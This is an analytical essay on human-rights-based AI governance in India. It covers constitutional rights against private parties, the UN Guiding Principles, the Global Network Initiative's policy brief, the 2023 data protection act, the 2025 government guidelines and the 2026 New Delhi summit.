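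*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how much hate speech stays online. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, and 80% of the hateful ones were still online five months later. Detection was particularly poor in non-European languages. None of the eight languages studied is native to India, so the figures can't be applied directly to Indian languages. The classifiers made too many mistakes to act alone, but they ranked hateful posts near the top, where human moderators could review them. At the staffing levels Twitter reported, though, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic were effectively unmoderated. Spanish and Portuguese are European languages with plenty of data, so the company's spending on moderators clearly matters as well as the language technology.

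### India as a test-bed

NITI Aayog's paper called India an "ideal test-bed" for AI. Basu and Hickok saw some promise in its "garage" plan, because India could lead other countries towards fairer uses of AI, but they feared that Indians would become "guinea pigs" for systems that might violate their rights. They suggested requiring each project to have clear benefits for India, so that a company could not come in, test its product and leave. They also wanted the processing done in India, where the developer would remain answerable to the government and under constitutional constraints. Writing in the same month, Sinha, Hickok and colleagues were more cautious about this. They wanted storage capacity in India but not necessarily a law that forces companies to keep data there.

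This worry has precedents. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, describes how companies test early versions of their products on vulnerable people or in places with weak legal safeguards. She notes that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica worked on elections in Kenya and Nigeria before it used its methods in Western democracies. Her other example, predictive policing by the American company Palantir in New Orleans, shows that poor communities in rich countries can be test subjects too.

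It would make little sense to complain about foreign data and also oppose all tests in India. A medical system built on data from American patients needs careful trials with Indian ones. The important questions are whether the people in a trial can refuse, whether they stand to gain, and whether anyone can stop it. The CIS conditions cover benefit and accountability but not consent, and a project that clearly benefits India may still do nothing for the neighbourhood where the police try it out.

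### Do the rules transfer?

The CIS authors took ALGO-CARE from a British study and their scheme for impact assessments from an American institute. Yet Basu and Hickok also advised the government to use India's existing constitutional standards rather than import principles from elsewhere. There is some tension between these positions, but their warning against "one-size-fits-all" regulation concerns differences between sectors such as policing and farming, so it doesn't rule out borrowing from other countries. The CIS authors also borrowed mostly procedure, so the standards for passing an assessment can still come from Indian law.

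However, procedures depend on institutions to carry them out. An impact assessment with public comments will achieve little if officials withhold the information or publish the notice in a language that residents cannot read. The Indian legal scholar Chinmayi Arun raises a similar concern in a book chapter, *AI and the Global South* (2019). According to Heath's (2020) summary, Arun argues that Southern countries have fewer resources and institutions to protect marginalised people's rights, and that efforts to reduce harm from AI must take those institutions into account.

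Png makes a more fundamental objection from a decolonial perspective, which looks for ways colonial rule still shapes who has power and whose knowledge counts. She draws on scholars who argue that international law took shape in institutions of imperial domination. She adds that theories of justice in AI governance rest on Western ethical values and make little use of Hindu, Muslim, African or Chinese legal thought. Even the idea of privacy draws too heavily on evidence about white, middle-class Westerners. If she is right, Indians may end up with rights designed around other people's lives. For example, a privacy notice written for the sole owner of a phone is not much use to a family who share one.

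This is an argument against treating Western ideas as universal, not against rights. Png cites Kenyan groups who challenged a national identity system under their own constitution's guarantees of privacy, equality and non-discrimination. Arun supports rights even more directly. According to Heath's summary, Arun favours an approach that is "human rights-centric, inclusive" and "context-driven", and discusses requiring human rights impact assessments when a company takes an existing system into a new market. Hickok and her colleagues had proposed something similar a year earlier.

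The Indian Constitution is the strongest answer to the charge that rights are a foreign import. Article 15 forbids the state to discriminate on grounds of religion, race, caste, sex or place of birth. Article 17 abolishes untouchability, for private people as well as officials. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the drafting committee, was a Dalit. Indian courts have to consider caste, which a fairness checklist from California may leave out. Oddly, Basu and Hickok bring up caste through a court judgment and do not mention Article 15 in their discussion of bias, though it would have made their case for Indian standards much stronger.

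Systems and rules made in India can be unjust too. Png quotes other scholars' observation that colonial legacies also shape the domestic law of post-colonial countries. Arun's examples of harm include Aadhaar, which an Indian software billionaire helped create and which she classes as exploitation by local elites. Aadhaar has shut people out of welfare, and a person can lose her rations because a fingerprint reader fails.

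Article 15 also has a weakness that matters for algorithms. It bars discrimination "on grounds only of" caste and the other listed traits, so a state-owned bank could argue that it had sorted applicants by neighbourhood, not caste. The doctrine of indirect discrimination, which Indian judges have taken partly from abroad, counters that defence. In *Nitisha v Union of India* (2021), the Supreme Court used a Canadian test to find that apparently neutral army rules discriminated against women officers. A Dalit refused by a state bank could make a similar argument if she could get the figures to support it.

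## How can rights be made to bind governments and companies?

A Dalit woman refused a loan by a private bank has a weaker constitutional claim than if a state bank had refused her, because fundamental rights mainly bind the state. The same limit makes it harder to bring constitutional claims against the private firms that build AI for police forces and welfare offices.

### Contracts and courts

In 2018 Sinha and colleagues proposed using contracts to close part of this gap. They accepted that Indian governments often lacked the staff and technology to build AI alone, and cited Microsoft's agreements with Karnataka on farming and with Telangana on eye screening for children. Under their proposal, the government would stay primarily accountable for any public service it delivered with AI. All its AI contracts would use the same wording to require developers to be transparent and respect constitutional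 standards. The government and outside experts would evaluate the developer throughout the work.

The man whom the police detained after a false face match is not a party to the contract, so he would normally have to sue the police, not the vendor. The contract would still help him, because the police could no longer argue that the vendor's code was secret. Uniform terms would also spare a small department from bargaining alone with a large supplier. But the police would have to enforce the contract against a company whose product they may want to keep, and a government contract would not bind the private bank.

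The Supreme Court seemed to go much further in January 2023, in *Kaushal Kishor v State of Uttar Pradesh*. Justice Ramasubramanian wrote for a majority that held Articles 19 and 21, on free speech and on life and liberty, enforceable against private individuals and entities (JURIST, *India Supreme Court rules fundamental rights enforceable against private parties*, 2023). The vote was four to one (Das, *Article 19 & 21 Rights Can Be Enforced Against Private Individuals*, 2023). Courts had mostly dealt with private violations by ordering the state to prevent them. On its face, the ruling lets victims take violators to court directly.

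Judges have not applied *Kaushal Kishor* consistently. In October 2025 two Supreme Court judges dismissed a petition from two medical practitioners whose WhatsApp account had been blocked. The bench asked, "Is WhatsApp a State?" (Anand (2025), *SC says no fundamental right to access WhatsApp*). The Delhi High Court similarly rejected a petition over a suspended X account, finding that X performs no public function (TaxGuru's *Writ Against X Account Suspension Not Maintainable* (2026)). Yet in July 2026 the same court reportedly relied on *Kaushal Kishor* to allow a constitutional petition against the private broadcaster TV Today Network, which had aired details that could identify a child victim of sexual assault. It upheld compensation of 200,000 rupees. This account comes from SuperKalam, an exam-preparation site, so the judgment itself may be narrower.

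These outcomes may be compatible, because the child had an established right to privacy, whereas the WhatsApp users could not name a fundamental right to an account. If that is the distinction, someone suing a private AI firm for exposing their medical records has a fair chance in court. The woman refused a loan has a much poorer one, since the ruling did not extend to equality under Article 14. A few rights bind private people by their own wording. AMLEGALS's *Fundamental Right of the Constitution of India Claimed Against a Private Person* lists Articles 15(2) and 17 among those the Court discussed. Article 15(2) forbids caste discrimination in access to shops, restaurants and hotels, so to rely on it she would have to persuade a judge that a lending app counts as a shop.

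### The UN Guiding Principles

International standards address companies more directly, but with less force. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in June 2011. Under these principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect rights, and both have a role in providing victims with a remedy. According to Principle 11, reproduced in Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Corporate Responsibility*, companies should avoid infringing rights and "address adverse human rights impacts with which they are involved". This conduct is expected of every business, even in countries whose laws require less.

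Human rights due diligence is how a company is supposed to meet that standard. For a firm that wants to sell face recognition to an Indian police force, it would go roughly like this:

1. The firm finds out whom the system could hurt. It measures errors on Indian faces, studies the law on surveillance, and talks to people whom the police are likely to stop.
2. It acts on what it finds. It fixes faults of its own, and uses its influence over the customer where the customer is the problem, for instance by forbidding use at protests. If that fails, it considers ending the contract.
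3. It tracks the results after the sale, such as how many people officers wrongly detain.
4. It reports publicly on what it found and did.

A firm that has caused or contributed to harm should also help to put it right. The process continues as long as the product is in use. An impact assessment is a more detailed study that can feed into this process. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* recommends one when a firm launches a product or enters a country, for example.

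The man in the cell can't sue the firm for skipping a step unless a legislature has made that step a legal requirement. The European Union has done this for some large companies, though it has since reduced the number covered. At a 2025 session of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN human rights office described the work as shared between companies, which carry out due diligence, and states, which ensure adequate protection (Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management*).

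Some activists distrust due diligence itself. Writing for Manushya, a group that works in Southeast Asia, Linis-Dinco (2026) objects in *Manushya’s Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the OECD's February 2026 guidance treats AI harms as business risks to be managed and neglects the exploitation of labour underlying them. The objection has some merit. A sales team doing due diligence is more likely to ask how to sell face recognition safely than whether to sell it at all. The Guiding Principles do allow for the second question when a firm considers withdrawing, but they leave the answer to the firm.

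### GNI's principles and company assessments

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) applies the same approach to the narrower problem of government demands that technology companies censor or spy on their users. Suppose a ministry phones an AI company and asks it to stop its chatbot from discussing a protest. Under the annex to GNI's brief, which applies GNI's principles to AI, the company should get the demand documented and check whether it is lawful, legitimate and necessary. It should read the demand as narrowly as possible, challenge it if it is disproportionate, and tell users about it where the law permits. The annex also calls for board oversight, records of government interventions, and a channel for complaints.

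Independent assessors periodically examine how member companies of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) carry out their commitments, and GNI's multi-stakeholder board then judges whether each company is making good-faith efforts to improve. GNI's *Artificial Intelligence & Emerging Technologies* describes using these assessments to explore members' AI policies and due diligence. In a 2025 interview with GNI, Hickok said that it had opened participation in the process, previously limited to board members, and was helping members from the Global Majority take part.

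The principles cover only freedom of expression and privacy. A footnote to the brief's annex puts discrimination caused by biased models outside their scope, but adds that companies should ideally include it in their due diligence. A company could therefore do well in a GNI assessment even if its model discriminates against Dalits.

GNI membership is voluntary, which is in tension with the warnings about self-regulation that Hickok signed in 2018. A critic could point out that she and her colleagues wanted a privacy commissioner to approve and enforce industry codes, but GNI has no regulator behind it. It can't fine a member or compensate a user, and a company that dislikes its assessment can leave. Companies also help govern and fund GNI, which assesses them. Hickok described work on "stakeholder engagement", including helping a company with the complexities of Myanmar, as a new source of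 revenue.

The best argument for GNI is that it addresses a danger that national law handles badly. A government that wants to read dissidents' messages will not pass a law requiring companies to refuse, and in some countries the courts will not help either. The company's own resistance may then be the only protection left, and a company is more likely to resist if it has promised to and outsiders will check. These outside checks also distinguish GNI membership from a company publishing principles and assessing its own compliance. GNI does not present membership as a reason not to legislate, and in its brief it asks governments to mandate assessments and remedies.

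The defence works well against government demands but much less well against harm that a company does through its own product. The 2018 papers mostly dealt with the second situation, in which the state can regulate and the user needs someone who can order the company to stop.

### Government interventions in AI

GNI and its AI working group wrote the policy brief, which focuses on governments, during 2025. They argued that research on AI and human rights had often neglected the part governments play in building AI as well as regulating it. They sort government activities into five kinds and three stages. The stages are infrastructure (chips, data centres, energy), development (collecting data, training and testing models) and deployment (using the product).

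| Kind of intervention | What it includes | Example in the brief | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hard" governance | Binding laws and court orders | The EU AI Act's data rules for high-risk systems | Development |
| "Soft" governance | Non-binding standards and guidelines | Singapore's AI Verify, a set of voluntary testing tools | Development and deployment |
| Investment | Public money, subsidies, incentives | India's subsidised computing for researchers and small firms | Infrastructure |
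| Procurement and use | Conditions on what the state buys and runs | Canada's compulsory algorithmic impact assessments | Deployment |
| Diffuse and informal | Pressure, diplomacy, policies on other matters | A Missouri attorney general's threat to investigate AI firms for political bias | Deployment |

The interventions in the last row are the hardest to challenge because a threatening phone call, unlike a statute, leaves little that a person can take to court. The Global Network Initiative judges all five kinds of intervention by a test from international law that closely resembles India's proportionality test.

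Canada's assessments are one of the brief's examples of protection, because federal bodies must examine an automated decision system for risks to the people it will affect. China also requires risk assessments, but developers there must show that their models comply with "core socialist values", and so may have to censor speech that international law protects. A compulsory assessment protects people only if it applies a standard that protects them, so a law that simply required Indian firms to "assess AI risk" could either protect rights or restrict them.

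GNI's main recommendation is that governments adopt a rights-based framework of laws and institutions, including risk-based human rights assessments with outside participation and remedies both inside and outside the courts. Governments should ban public uses of AI that are likely to do severe or irreparable harm, and publish an inventory of the uses they keep. They should put surveillance under clear public laws with independent oversight, and be cautious about making platforms liable for AI-generated content, since platforms that fear liability remove too much. Companies should publish their impact assessments and push back against unlawful demands.

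The brief's warning about liability suits technology companies, and Google and Meta were in the working group. But CIS and other civil society organisations were also members, and the brief allows governments to assign liability for clearly defined harms. The acknowledgements name 16 institutions and three individuals but not Hickok, so the brief counts as GNI's position while she was managing director, not as her own writing.

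### What India has enacted since 2018

Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, five years after the Srikrishna committee's draft. The government issued the rules under it in November 2025 and set most of the substantive duties to begin in May 2027.

Unlike section 43A, the Act applies to public bodies as well as companies. But the central government can exempt any state agency by notification, on grounds such as security and public order, and agencies can process data without consent to provide benefits and licences. Much of the law may therefore still not apply to the police and welfare offices that most worried the CIS authors. Sinha and colleagues had also asked how a privacy law should treat publicly available data used to train algorithms. The Act excludes personal data that people have made public themselves, which largely settles the question in developers'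 favour.

| Request in 2018 | Position under the 2023 Act and 2025 rules |
|---|---|
| Explanation of automated decisions | No such right. People can ask for a summary of their data and of what the holder does with it. |
| Opting out of automated decisions | No such right. People can withdraw consent, but only where the processing depends on it. |
| Impact assessment | Yearly, but only for "significant" data holders that the government designates. They report the main findings to a regulator and need not publish them. |
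| Redress | A complaint to the data holder, then to the Data Protection Board, then an appeal to a tribunal. No compensation. |

The designated companies must also check that their algorithms are unlikely to endanger people's rights. This check is the closest the law comes to an algorithmic impact assessment, but it doesn't include the outside researchers and public comments that Sinha and colleagues thought essential.

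The new Act will weaken redress by repealing Section 43A, which lets people claim compensation from a company that was careless with sensitive data. The Board can impose penalties of up to 250 crore (2.5 billion) rupees, but the money goes to the government. It can also fine a person up to 10,000 rupees for a false or frivolous complaint. India has granted only two of the four requests, both in part.

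No general AI law has followed. In December 2025, a member of the lower house introduced an Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill, which would create a statutory ethics committee and allow fines of up to five crore rupees. But it was a private member's bill, and Parliament had not passed one since 1970.

### The government's case for existing law

The electronics and IT ministry set out its alternative in the non-binding *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025. The government argues that India's existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumers and crime already cover many of the harms people fear from AI, and it sees no need for a separate statute given its current assessment of the risks. It also argues that a detailed law could soon be out of date and could slow the spread of a technology that India needs for its development. One of the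 guidelines' seven principles is therefore to favour innovation over restraint, other things being equal. The ministry wants companies to adopt voluntary safeguards and set up grievance channels, while new expert bodies watch for gaps that Parliament might later fill with targeted amendments.

Industry also argues that fixed rules burden small firms most. The 2018 research by Sinha and colleagues offers some of the best evidence for this. Health care start-ups told them that clinical trials were expensive and slow, and that an AI product could be obsolete before it was approved. But the same firms complained that they had no clear regulation to follow and that doctors did not trust products without official approval. A well-designed binding rule might have helped their business.

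Not all of the large American developers want voluntary rules. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of five of them. Anthropic wants a new agency that can block a model's release, whereas Google prefers that developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body supervised by the government. Meta rejects review before release and argues that even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead.

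India's case for relying on existing law is reasonable where that law gives people a remedy. A buyer cheated by an AI shopping assistant, for example, can go to a consumer court. The case is much weaker for automated decisions by the state, because the new data law gives people no right to an explanation or to opt out, and an exempted agency may owe them nothing under it. The government also doesn't always favour light regulation. The Global Network Initiative notes that India's rules for online platforms require the use of AI tools to detect and remove misinformation, deepfakes and illegal content. In February 2026 the government tightened those rules, requiring labels on AI-generated material and cutting the deadline for taking down content after an official order from 36 hours to three. It has been more willing to regulate what companies let Indians post than how its own departments use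 AI.

### The New Delhi summit and the MAP-AI letter

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in a series that began in Britain. To prepare for it, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi had launched a project called Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI). According to GNI's *Enabling multistakeholder approaches to AI governance* (2025), they wanted to build on the government's emphasis on inclusion and the Global South and to support under-represented voices. Hickok was one of the people behind the project's events, according to the university.

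More than 80 countries endorsed the summit's closing declaration, whose commitments are voluntary. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which was the source of the CIS scheme for impact assessments, criticised the commitments as generic promises. In its October 2026 open letter, *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*, MAP-AI credits the New Delhi summit and a UN dialogue in Geneva with bringing in a wider range of governments and other participants, but it also asks future summits to hold participants to their commitments.

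Eighty organisations and experts had endorsed the letter when it appeared. They want governments to base both their own AI rules and international cooperation on human rights law, and to make those rules through open processes even when the matter is urgent. They want several linked initiatives rather than one comprehensive treaty with a single global regulator. The UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance would build agreement on a common minimum.

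This is realistic, since the governments that matter most are unlikely to accept a global regulator soon, and a single regulator would be a tempting target for capture. But where several bodies share the work, a company or government can favour the least demanding one, and an injured person may not know which to approach. The letter's main request to companies is to adopt or better implement the UN Guiding Principles, the OECD's guidelines and GNI's own principles. Without national laws behind these standards, compliance again depends on the companies' good will.

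The letter also responds to warnings from company leaders and employees about frontier AI, the most capable models. MAP-AI welcomes the attention but holds that these fears should reinforce concern about harms that people have documented for years, not replace it. The harms it lists are discriminatory outputs, the exploitation of data workers, environmental damage, surveillance, and military uses that break humanitarian law.

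Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compared the letter, which by then had 84 signatories, mostly from the Global Majority, with three others. One was *Pacing the Frontier*, addressed to the US government by 1,386 employees of AI companies. All four treat independent oversight as essential, yet few people signed more than one. The two sets of concerns could most plausibly reinforce each other on oversight, because an outside evaluator with access to a model could test it for caste bias as well as dangerous capabilities, provided someone includes caste in the tests. Anjum writes that GNI's November 2026 forum also aimed to place human rights more directly at the centre of AI safety.

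Hickok co-wrote an article in the Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI governance (MAP-AI)* for July 2026 on what the UN's AI dialogue could learn from earlier UN talks on the information society. She also co-wrote the comparison of AI companies, as third of five authors. In it, Pielemeier and colleagues call for governance that is inclusive, grounded in human rights, and clear about who is responsible and liable. Liability matters particularly for the people in the 2018 papers. The agency that Anthropic proposes could block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but a woman refused a loan by software built on a model would still need a discrimination law and somewhere to take her claim.
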